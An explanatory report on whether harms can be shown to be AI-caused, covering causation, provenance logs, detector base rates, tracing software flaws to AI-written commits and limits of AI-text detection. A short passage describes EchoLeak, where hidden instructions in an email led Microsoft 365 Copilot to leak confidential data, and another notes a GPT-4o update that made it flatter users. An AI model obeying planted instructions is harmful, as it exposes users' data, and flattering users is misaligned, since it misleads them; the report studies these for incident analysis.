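# Can harms caused by AI systems be detected as AI-caused?

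## What would it take to show that AI caused a harm?

AI systems write software, answer questions and, when set up as agents, run commands and submit forms on their own. They are involved in many events, some of which go badly. A harm is AI-caused if it would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without the AI system's output or action. It can be hard to tell whether a particular harm meets that definition, as an invented case shows.

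A hospital pays its suppliers through a program that an outside software company maintains. One Monday the program stops partway through the payment run. No supplier is paid for three days, the firm that delivers dialysis fluid holds back a shipment, and some patients have to travel to another clinic. Engineers find that a single line of code fails when an invoice has no tax number, and one invoice that Monday had none. A programmer had added the line four months earlier with an AI coding assistant open on the screen.

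There are four questions to ask about this failure:

- Did anyone notice the harm?
- Was AI involved? That is, did an AI system produce something, or take an action, that forms part of the events leading to the harm?
- Did the AI's part make the difference?
- Who is responsible?

People tend to run these together, but an answer to one doesn't settle the next. The hospital noticed the harm at once, because payments stopped. Its engineers could repair the line the same afternoon without asking who or what wrote it, since the repair doesn't depend on the answer. The same gap can open in much bigger events. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on whether AI accidents would lead to political action, describes AI's contribution as not yet confirmed. (Had the hospital's flawed line added a few cents to every patient's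 bill instead, perhaps nobody would have noticed anything.)

Even if the software company can prove that the assistant wrote the line, that doesn't establish that the assistant caused the harm. The programmer might have made the same assumption unaided, or the line might have been harmless until someone changed another part of the program and let incomplete invoices through. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), who edit a public catalogue of reported AI harms, treat causation as a claim about what would have happened without the AI system's behaviour. They accept that this sometimes cannot be determined.

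Showing that AI caused a harm is difficult partly because "without the AI" can mean different things. Gold, Green and Sanders (2016), in *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation*, a teaching module for law students, insist on specifying both the act and the outcome before asking whether one caused the other. The assistant's faulty line of code clearly made the difference if the alternative is a correct line. But if the alternative is what the same programmer would have written alone, the answer depends on how often such programmers make that mistake. Both comparisons are reasonable, and courts have their own tests for this.

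When an Uber test vehicle crashed fatally in Arizona in 2018, it was clear from the start that an automated driving system was involved. Yet *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that even the detailed investigation that followed may not be enough to tell whether the cause lay in human oversight, the programming of the sensors or wider flaws in the AI.

Deciding who is responsible is a further step. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, reports duty, breach, causation and harm as separate findings, so it can identify a party that breached a duty without affecting the outcome. The software company might be such a party if it skipped a code review that would have missed the flaw anyway. Even if the assistant's line of code did cause the harm, blame could still fall on the programmer who accepted it, the company that shipped it untested or the hospital that had no backup.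 *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes such a mixture of human habits, AI failure and weak oversight as typical.

It's possible to decide who pays for a harm without first establishing what caused it. About 60% of the awards from the American vaccine-injury fund come from settlements in which the government never rules on whether the vaccine caused the injury, according to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026).

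### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence of AI involvement is a provenance record, which is information stored at the time about who or what made something or took an action. In the hospital case, this could be the assistant's log of the session or an authorship signature, an explicit mark in the code change that names the AI tool, such as a co-author line. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what a full log of an agent would contain: the prompts, any outside material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the times of each.

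The AI developer and the company that deploys the system usually hold these records, and the victim usually has none. The records are also kept for a limited time, if at all. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in August 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no storage. Under a 30-day rule, the log of the hospital's flawed line would have been deleted three months before the payments failed. If the programmer had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the model's developer would never have had a log.

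A good record does not always show what caused a harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. OpenAI had complete access to its own system, but Ezell and colleagues note that it could say only that several changes, each apparently beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

Without a record, investigators can look for traces, which are features of the text, code or behaviour itself that suggest AI produced it. Examples might include a turn of phrase or a style of commenting code. Traces are attractive to victims and outsiders because anyone who has the item can look for them, but what they can reveal is limited. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives this limit for text. Suppose a detector is given an even mix of human and AI texts, along with the exact probability that each source would produce each possible text. The best it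 can do is pick the likelier source each time, which is wrong whenever the less likely source wrote the text. Its error rate is then half the overlap between the two distributions. A longer text may carry more evidence and shrink the overlap, but a single line of code that any programmer or assistant might write carries almost none.

The remaining kind of evidence is statistical excess, meaning more cases than would have occurred anyway. In 1910 the city of Rochester, New York, let sewage-polluted river water mix with its drinking supply, and a man who drank the water at work caught typhoid. He couldn't rule out milk, houseflies or an infected passenger on the streetcar as the source, but in 1919 the court held that a jury could reasonably infer that the water had made him ill. The court's opinion, which Gold and colleagues reproduce, relied partly on the health officer's figures. The city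 had 223 typhoid cases in 1910, 50 more than in any of the previous nine years, and 180 of them fell between August and November.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applies similar reasoning to vocabulary. In December 2025, 50% of the biomedical abstracts examined contained the word "these", compared with 33% projected from the 2018 to 2022 trend, before chatbots spread. If the projection is right, AI accounts for the word's presence in at least 17% of abstracts. A third of abstracts would have contained the word anyway, so the extra 17% must come from the other 67%, which raises the minimum share of AI-assisted abstracts to 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. Pooling many such words and analyzing full papers gave a figure of 89%.

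The estimate depends on the "no AI" baseline. People may have picked up words common in AI text from reading it, or started to avoid them, and either would shift the estimate. The figure also measures only AI involvement, not harm. To use excess in the hospital case, someone would need counts of payment failures at many hospitals, before and after their suppliers adopted coding assistants. A public authority might have such counts, or be able to demand them, but one hospital with one failure does not have them.

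The victim does have evidence of the harm itself, such as the missed payments, the dates, and the patients sent elsewhere. This evidence matters because developers' automatic monitoring misses a lot. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm.

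### How far to trust a detector

Software that looks for traces makes mistakes, and four measures describe how much its output is worth.

- The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that the detector wrongly labels as AI-made.
- Recall is the share of AI-made items that it catches.
- The base rate is the share of all the items examined that are AI-made.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are AI-made.

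Precision is what an investigator with a flag in hand wants to know, and it follows from the other three:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Schnell gives the example of a detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-made, the detector flags 95 of the 100 AI-made essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so its precision is 95 / 590, about 16%. If half the essays are AI-made, its precision is 95%.

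Low base rates also cause trouble in practice. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models spot invented citations in reference lists. If 2% of entries are invented, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. When targets are rare, the false positive rate matters most. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images at a base rate of 1%. One detector had 57% precision, while an ensemble of several detectors had 13% because its false positive rate was more than nine times as high.

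These inputs have to be estimated for the kind of text being tested. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its thresholds to give 1% false positives on benchmark text and found higher rates on real web pages. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) had a better check because it could use essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. The detectors GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled those essays simply as AI. The study could not estimate recall, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. The base rate is often unknown for the same reason.

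When AI use is common, a flag that AI was involved in a harm is more likely to be correct but less informative. Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's code, and its lines are as likely to be faulty as a person's. A faulty line then has a 90% chance of being AI's. AI's involvement would be easy to establish, but it would be very weak evidence that the harm depended on AI.

### Distinctive and ordinary harms

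Some harms make their cause obvious. Gold and colleagues give the example of a passenger who breaks an arm when a car hits a tree, where hardly anything else could have caused the break. If the same passenger later develops lung cancer, smoking, radon and asbestos are all possible causes, and the exposure may have happened decades earlier. Lawyers use the term "signature disease" for an illness with only one known cause. Gold and colleagues' example is a vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy.

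Even a signature disease can be attributed to the wrong cause. Schachtman Law's *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual* (2026), a post on a legal commentator's blog, objects that this cancer also occurs, though rarely, in young women who weren't exposed to DES. Asbestosis has only one cause by definition, but doctors often can't distinguish it from other scarring of the lungs. The objection seems right, and it suggests treating distinctiveness as a matter of degree.

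AI produces a few fairly distinctive harms. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an attacker to send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data. Such instructions make sense only if a language model will read them. But the stolen data would look like any other stolen data, so an investigator who never found the email would have no distinctive evidence that AI was involved.

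The hospital's failure is an ordinary kind of harm. Programs failed on missing fields long before AI wrote any of them, and the four months between the line of code and the breakdown left time for other changes. When a harm is ordinary, the damage alone is almost no evidence that AI caused it. Showing that it did requires records or an excess of such harms over what would be expected without AI, and both kinds of evidence can fall short. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues report that it is unclear exactly when the algorithmic components entered the process, which makes it hard to compare accusations before and after.

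### Missing AI's part, or blaming AI wrongly

If an investigation misses AI's part in a harm, the software company repairs one line and the assistant keeps writing the same assumption into other customers' programs. If the investigation wrongly blames AI, the company bans the assistant and feels safer, but does not fix the untested change that broke the payment run.

In a 2023 experiment that Schnell recounts, the same AI detectors made mistakes in both directions. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English test essays by non-native speakers, all human-written, and on average the detectors labelled 61.3% of them as AI-made. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, so actual AI involvement made the essays look more human. Those detectors are old, and the admissions study suggests that current ones wrongly flag far fewer people.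 But even with an accurate detector, someone can correctly establish that AI wrote the hospital's line and then wrongly assume that the line caused the harm.

Missed cases are probably harder to count than false accusations, because nobody complains about AI involvement they didn't notice. A wrongly accused student will object, and researchers can check how often detectors wrongly flag human work by testing them on writing that predates chatbots.

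This matters to people who expect small AI failures to serve as warning shots, which are harmful or alarming events, short of catastrophe, that could lead people to act against a larger AI risk. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a warning shot succeeds only if people perceive the event as caused by AI. A failure that engineers close as an ordinary bug can't meet that condition.

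## Can a software flaw be traced to AI-written code?

Software is probably the best place to look for AI's part in a harm, because programmers keep detailed histories of their work. They store a project's code in a repository, and each saved change, called a commit, carries a date, an author's name and a short message. When someone finds a security flaw in a public project, the maintainers or the operators of a vulnerability database usually publish an advisory about it. Many flaws also get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. In principle, an investigator can start from the advisory and work back to the person or AI system that wrote the faulty line.

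Hanqing Zhao and other researchers at Georgia Tech have been trying to trace software flaws to AI-written code at scale since May 2025. Their public tracker, Vibe Security Radar, is named after "vibe coding", the practice of describing a program to an AI tool and accepting the code without reading it closely.

### From the advisory back to the tool

The Radar works through five steps:

1. It collects advisories from public vulnerability databases.
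2. It looks for the commit that fixed each flaw, using links in the databases or, failing that, a search of the code-hosting site GitHub.
3. It runs "git blame" on the code that the fix changed. This standard command shows which commit last touched each line, and so points to the commit that may have introduced the flaw.
4. It checks that commit for the authorship signatures of 40 AI coding tools, such as co-author lines and bot email addresses.
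5. A language model studies the fix to work out what the flaw was, then judges whether the AI-signed commit really introduced it. If the model finds no likely culprit among the signed commits, the Radar drops the case.

The second step eliminates most advisories. In March 2026, the *Vibe Security Radar* dashboard from Georgia Tech's SSLab listed 46,831 advisories, but only 24% had a usable fix, which left about 11,200 flaws to investigate. The hospital payment program with the missing tax number would not have been listed, because its code is private and a crash of that kind isn't a security flaw.

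The third step can also go wrong. Researchers call this way of tracing bugs SZZ, and *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that it is known to pick the wrong commit when a change only reformatted the code or combined several tasks. An agent that tidied up a file could be blamed for a person's old mistake. If the flaw is a missing check, the fix may only add lines, which leaves git blame with no obvious line to trace. This matters because Zhao, in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, gives software built without any authentication as a typical agent failure.

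The language model in the last step should catch some of these errors, though the project warns that it can misjudge borderline cases. Even if it made no mistakes, it could only establish that the signed commit introduced the flaw, because the commit history doesn't show what the programmer would have written without AI.

### What the counts mean

The Radar found about 18 cases in 2025. In 2026 it found 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. These add up to 74, the total that *VibeGuard* (2026) gives for March 20. The dashboard later showed 78 cases through March 24, with 43 rated critical or high in severity. When the Italian magazine Panorama checked some time after mid-July for *Vibe Coding*, the total and end date had not changed. The Radar's public figures therefore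 do not cover most of 2026.

Zhao's team thinks the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases across open-source software. The team bases this estimate on projects like OpenClaw, which has over 300 security advisories and, according to Zhao, relies heavily on vibe coding. The team could confirm only around 20 cases there because OpenClaw's developers had removed most of the AI tools' traces. The estimate is an informed guess from a few projects the team knows well, and other projects could give a quite different multiplier.

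Zhao also argues more generally that the count is too low. ThreatCluster's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reproduces the argument from The Register. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. If AI were responsible for only 74 of some 50,000 public vulnerabilities, AI code would have to be orders of magnitude safer than human code, which Zhao doesn't find credible.

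The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. The Radar could investigate only the advisories with a fix, about a quarter of the total, and its 78 cases are about 0.7% of those. Many flaws disclosed in early 2026 also date from years when AI wrote little code, and many AI-signed commits presumably go into small projects that nobody audits. Even if AI code were just as flawed as human code, its share of disclosed flaws should therefore be lower than its share of new commits.

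### Tools that sign their work look worse

Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Code Tools Linked to Increased Vulnerabilities in Software*. It would be a mistake to conclude that it writes the least secure code. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that it shows up most mainly because it "always leaves a signature", whereas the suggestions that GitHub Copilot makes while someone types leave no trace at all. (Claude Code is also very widely used.)

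How often programmers disclose their use of AI can vary widely by tool. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) examined 14,300 GitHub commits and found that 80.5% of those involving Claude explicitly credited the tool, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. If each tool introduced 100 flaws and programmers credited the tools at those rates, a tracker that relies on signatures could find about 80 of Claude's flaws and 9 of Copilot's. Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools and related terms, so the sample omits commits that never mention AI. The true disclosure rates are therefore probably lower for every tool, and the gap between tools may be different.

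Disclosure also changes over time. In Kraishan's data, explicit credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% in late 2025, so some of the rise in the Radar's counts may come from programmers crediting AI tools more often. Developers have a mild reason not to give credit, since commits with explicit credit drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments. Sometimes a default setting determines whether a tool is credited. Microsoft changed the default for adding Copilot as a co-author in Visual Studio Code in three consecutive releases. A change like that could make a tool's security record suddenly seem much better or worse.

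Signatures seem reliable when they are present. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) took a random sample of 100 commits attributed to AI assistants, and two of its authors confirmed the attribution in all 99 that they could check. But they checked against each commit's own metadata and message, so this mostly shows that software can read signatures correctly. It doesn't show which lines in the commit the AI wrote. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for coding agents in the repair of security flaws, refers to "candidate" AI-associated fixes and does not claim to have verified who wrote them.

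### Can a detector replace a missing signature?

Zhao's team wants to recognise AI code that lacks a signature by features of the code itself, such as variable names and error handling. The best test so far of whether this can work is *Agent or Human?* (October 2026), in which Horikawa, Li and colleagues collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established open-source repositories. They used signatures to label the work of five coding agents, then masked those signatures and tested whether detectors could still pick out the agents' commits in repositories not used in training.

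The detectors distinguished agent commits from human ones better than chance. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best detector, a fairly simple model of word frequencies, reached 0.859. GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model, scored 0.802 on a smaller sample after seeing 16 examples.

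Agents had signed only 5.9% of the commits in the test. At that base rate, the best detector had a precision of 0.332 and a recall of 0.497, despite an AUC of 0.859. In 100,000 commits, 5,900 would be by agents. The detector would catch about 2,930 of these and miss about 2,970, or half. It would also wrongly flag about 5,900 commits by people, so two-thirds of the commits it flagged would be human. A stricter threshold doesn't help much. When Horikawa and colleagues took only the top 1% of scores from one of the other detectors, precision was just 0.316 and recall fell to 0.053.

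In these figures, "human" means only that a commit has no recognised AI signature. Some of the false alarms may be unsigned AI work that the detector correctly spotted, in which case its true precision is higher. But commits that someone deliberately stripped of signatures may differ from the signed ones in the test. Horikawa and colleagues say they don't know in which direction the errors bias the result.

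Most of the detectors' signal came from the commit message, which is more discouraging for Zhao's plan than the precision figure. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human commits in the same repositories. A programmer who tells the agent to write short messages would remove most of the evidence. When the word-frequency detector was given only the code change, its AUC fell to 0.716. Agents also tend to make bigger changes, so Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month. On those pairs, the code alone gave an AUC of 0.533 for Claude Code, barely better than chance.

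The detectors also worked poorly on agents that were missing from their training data. When Claude Code was left out, the word-frequency model's AUC on its commits was 0.524, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Another model, which relied more on the length of messages and changes, had an AUC of 0.702, but it caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at the threshold chosen for known agents. Three less common agents were easier to recognise, though the detectors were tested on far fewer of their commits.

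Performance also varied over time. One detector's AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then rose to 0.78 by August 2026, although nobody had retrained it. The most likely reason is that fewer Copilot commits carried a standard message template in the months between.

Two other studies from 2026 may differ less than they appear to on how hard the problem is. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) separated AI from human pull requests, which are proposals to merge one or more commits into a project, with an F1 score of 0.89 on a sample that was half AI and half human. (F1 combines precision and recall into a single number.) If the errors were evenly split between the two groups, the same detector would have a precision of about 34% when only 5.9% of pull requests were from AI, almost exactly what Horikawa and colleagues found. Ghaleb also found that the description of a change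 was far more useful for detection than the code, which scored 0.65 on its own.

Ghaleb found evidence that pull requests labeled as human-written are sometimes written by AI, which may be the study's most useful finding for anyone tracing flaws. Of 6,618 pull requests that a widely used dataset had classed as human, 334, or 5%, contained explicit signs of AI authorship. Ghaleb read the 40 that looked most like AI work and found such signs in 14. Most of the other 26 followed patterns typical of agents, but there was no way to confirm that an agent had written them.

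In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on code without commit messages, and the results were much worse. Their benchmark has two million samples, with code from 77 models in nine languages. In the hardest version of the human-or-AI task, they trained detectors on solutions to programming exercises in three languages, then used a test that also included other languages and other kinds of software. Every trained detector scored below random guessing. Unfamiliar kinds of software lowered scores more than unfamiliar languages did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to reason step by step, scored 62 out of 100 on a 5% sample, compared with 46 for guessing.

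Many of the models in AICD Bench are old, so the exact scores may not apply to current tools, but the detectors' mistakes are still informative. Every detector mislabelled certain samples of human code as AI, but no sample of AI code was labelled human by all of them. When a model had rewritten or completed a person's code, the best detector labelled the result fully AI-made 58% of the time and recognised the mixture only 39% of the time. Such mixed code is common in practice, and an investigator would want to know who wrote which part.

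Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over a proposed change to an open-source media player. The change touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, and over 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits carried no signature, and nothing else in the evidence shows who was right.

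### Do AI's mistakes look different?

A flaw might show whether a person or an AI wrote it, even if the surrounding code doesn't. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, ran a detector over the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories and more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. AI's share varied a lot by type of weakness. The detector labelled 50.7% of the files as AI-made for one weakness involving incorrectly escaped output, and 43.1% for one involving weak cryptography. Across all types, people introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities. Severity didn't distinguish the two groups, with a median score of 7.0 for AI and 7.1 for humans, but attackers could reach AI's flaws over a network somewhat more often (86.8% against 80.8%).

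It's hard to know how much of this to believe, because all of it depends on the detector. Its accuracy on a balanced benchmark was 0.718, and its precision and recall imply that it wrongly labelled about 29% of human files as AI-made. Wang and colleagues report AI shares for whole languages ranging from 25% for Java to 45% for TypeScript, so false alarms could account for all of the Java figure and much of the others. The detector also put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November that year. The benchmark's human code dates from 2008 to 2010, so the detector may partly be separating new code from old, which could explain the 2022 figures. The over-represented weaknesses could then just be ones that occur in modern, repetitive code, whoever writes it.

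Repetition is a more promising clue. Wang and colleagues report near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, which they attribute to shared models. Zhao warns that an attacker who finds one such pattern can search for it across thousands of repositories. If the hospital's faulty assumption about tax numbers turned up in almost the same form at 50 unconnected companies, a common source would be much more likely than 50 independent mistakes. That source might be an old tutorial or forum answer, so an investigator would want to check whether the template predates coding assistants.

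Agents can also copy mistakes from the project they are working on. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tests whether agents repeat existing flaws in the code they write. A copied flaw will resemble the human original, so a search for distinctively AI-like mistakes will miss it.

Human and AI code do seem to contain different mixes of defects. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) classified defects in both and found that over 56% of those in human Python were problems with interfaces between parts of a program, which clearly differed from the AI samples. Such a difference helps describe thousands of defects, but it is very weak evidence of whether a human or an AI made any one of them.

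### Does AI-written code have more flaws?

A less ambitious approach is to compare flaw rates instead of tracing the origin of individual flaws. The results so far conflict, partly because the studies count different things.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, looked for code that fails quietly, such as a function that reports success after failing to save the data. A rule-based scanner found 0.435 serious problems per file in 955 AI-attributed files and 0.242 in 955 human ones, a ratio of 1.8. The AI-attributed files had more problems per file in all three programming languages. But the two sets of files came from different repositories, so the projects may differ in ways unrelated to AI, and a pattern that the scanner flags won't always cause a failure.

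Studies that track code after it is written report more favorable results for AI. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, checked whether AI or a human had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it. For all three agents it examined, AI had made that last change less often than its share of the project's commits would predict. The comparison covered over 60 million bug fixes, and in a spot check, line-by-line tracing gave the same answer about AI or human authorship in 99% of cases. The comparison could still understate how many bugs the agents cause, because it counts only bugs that people fixed. The census also found that agents' commits mention bug fixes more often than human commits do, so agents may be fixing many of their own mistakes.

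Another problem is that people who use AI heavily may just be busier. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tests for this by comparing bug fixes with new features, which defects shouldn't cause. At one company, authors followed up with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests than after others, but they also followed up with a new feature 4.8 points more often. A direct comparison of the two outcomes showed a difference of 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper calls this result suggestive, since there was no way to tell whether a fix concerned the same files as the earlier pull request.

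These findings are compatible. AI code could contain more of the patterns that scanners flag without needing more repairs in the following week, especially if its failures go unnoticed for a long time. So far, there's decent evidence that AI changes the kinds of problems in code, but it's unclear whether it raises the rate of serious flaws.

### When AI writes most of the code

The share of code written by AI varies widely across repositories and companies. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an estimate that 28.66% of GitHub repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026. In the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues used to test detectors over time, signed Claude Code commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8% of all commits by August 2026. The share is much higher at some companies. Google says agents generate 75% of its new code, according to *Coding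 Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, and the head of Claude Code at Anthropic said in late 2025 that the tool wrote all of his contributions to it.

In a company where AI writes nearly all the code, an investigator can safely guess that AI wrote any faulty line and hardly needs a detector. An AI signature on the faulty commit adds little information, because almost every sound commit has one too.

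Counting the flaws that came from AI also becomes a poor way to tell whether AI made things worse. Suppose, using Parris's ratio, that AI code has 1.8 times as many serious flaws as human code. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, it will account for about 94% of the flaws, compared with 90% if AI and human code were equally good. Someone looking only at AI's share could easily overlook that difference, even though the company would have 72% more flaws than if people had written all of that code.

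The useful question is therefore whether flaws became more common after developers adopted AI. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) treats each repository's first agent-generated pull request as the date of adoption, then compares monthly changes in code quality with those in similar repositories that serve as controls. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) uses earlier estimates of this kind as its benchmark, in which warnings from code-checking tools rose by 30% and code complexity by 41% after adoption. Such results can show that AI probably made a body of software worse, but not that it caused any particular flaw.

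The answer also depends on whether flaws are counted per line of code or in total. If agents let a team write three times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the team's customers face three times as many flaws, and whether AI "caused" the extra ones depends on whether that code would otherwise have existed. It is also getting harder to find human-written code to compare with AI-written code. Horikawa and colleagues found that commits without AI signatures had longer messages and changed more lines per file than commits from the years before coding assistants. Some of that difference may come from unsigned AI work and some from people adapting to new tools. A company where AI already writes nearly everything has few recent human commits to use for comparison.

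## Can AI-generated text and images be told apart from human work?

Detectors do better on ordinary prose than on code, where the strongest evidence of an AI agent was usually the prose in its commit messages. The best detectors now catch nearly all text written entirely by an AI, and they almost never flag a person's work by mistake. They are much less reliable when an AI has rewritten a person's writing or when a new model has just come out.

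### What the theory rules out

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how much two sources of text differ. For any set of texts, such as all essays containing the word "these", there is a probability that a human's text falls in the set and a probability that an AI's does. TV is the largest gap between these two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if both sources produce every possible text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

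Total variation distance (TV) also equals 1 minus the overlap between the two sources. Schnell's lowest possible error on an even mix of the two is half the overlap, or ½(1 − TV).

The texts that a detector flags are themselves a set, so its recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive from this a limit on the AUC, the ranking score used earlier for commit detectors:

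AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.9, a detector's error is at least 5% and its AUC at most 0.995. But even then, a detector with a 1% false positive rate misses at least 9% of AI texts. If TV is 0.3, the error is at least 35%, the AUC is at most 0.755, and a detector with the same false positive rate misses at least 69% of AI texts.

These formulas don't give the value of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues expected it to shrink as models got better at imitating people, which would make detection steadily harder. Their evidence was a weak basis for a forecast because it came from a simple artificial language and four sizes of GPT-2, a model released in 2019.

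Even if TV is small, evidence can accumulate across many texts from the same source. Suppose an investigator has many posts from one social media account, all written either by a person or by an AI. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the TV between whole collections of posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The number of posts needed is proportional to 1/TV², which is about 11 for a TV of 0.3 and 100 for a TV of 0.1. A stricter accuracy target raises the number further. In one of the paper's experiments, a simple detector's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two texts from the same source instead of one.

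The argument requires that TV be above zero and that all the texts come from the same source. The texts should also be independent of each other. Sentences in one essay share a topic, so a longer essay usually adds less evidence than the same number of words from separate texts. Schnell notes that extra text can't make the ideal detector worse, but doesn't necessarily reduce its error to zero. An account shared by a person and an AI would break the same-source condition. The argument can therefore help a platform find bots with thousands of posts, but it isn't much help to someone with a single threatening letter.

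### Text that an AI wrote from start to finish

The best current results come from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave language models one document at a time, with no examples, tools or web access, and asked who had supplied the ideas and who had written the prose. The 36,427 documents came from 24 public datasets and included student essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and academic papers.

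Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial AI-text detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts reliably known to be written by humans, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram flagged none.

A detector's recall can't exceed its false positive rate by more than the total variation distance between the human and AI text, so that distance must be at least about 0.97 for the human and fully AI-generated text in these datasets. Models have improved enormously since 2023, but they still don't write like the people in these datasets, at least when nobody is trying hard to disguise the result.

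These results warrant some caution, partly because one of the paper's authors works for Pangram's maker. The datasets are also public, so the models may have seen some of the texts in training, although accuracy on 200 newer stories was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human-written, and no independent record shows who wrote them.

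Detection was less reliable for texts that an AI wrote, rewrote or polished from a person's ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI prose in 81% of such texts, compared with 96.5% of fully AI-generated ones. ProseLens, an older-style trained detector, recognised it in only 48% of the mixed texts. Part of the difficulty is that it's debatable whether very lightly edited text should count as AI prose. The lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram doesn't count very light edits as AI prose, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on this category.

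Detectors can also rely on faulty reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes took a date from before the era of language models as proof that a human wrote the text. When it did this on texts that expressed human ideas in AI-written prose, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

### When a new model appears

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) reach a much gloomier conclusion in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 model versions rewrite each one. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released these versions between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model condensed the abstract into key points, then expanded them into a new abstract. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on these rewrites and set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts.

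A detector trained on the version it had to recognise caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. But a journal will often face a new model before anyone has trained a detector on it. For 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor from the same company, a detector trained only on the predecessors still caught at least 85%. For the other two, it caught 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, compared with more than 99% for the Meta version just before Muse-Glimmer. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

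One remedy is to run all 23 detectors and flag an abstract if any of them gives a positive result. This caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector adds its own 1% of false alarms. (If the false alarms had been independent, the total would have been about 21%.) A single detector trained on all 23 versions kept false alarms to 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of them.

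Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2. It flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, even though a rewrite counted as missed only if Pangram labeled it fully human. The miss rate ranged by field from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

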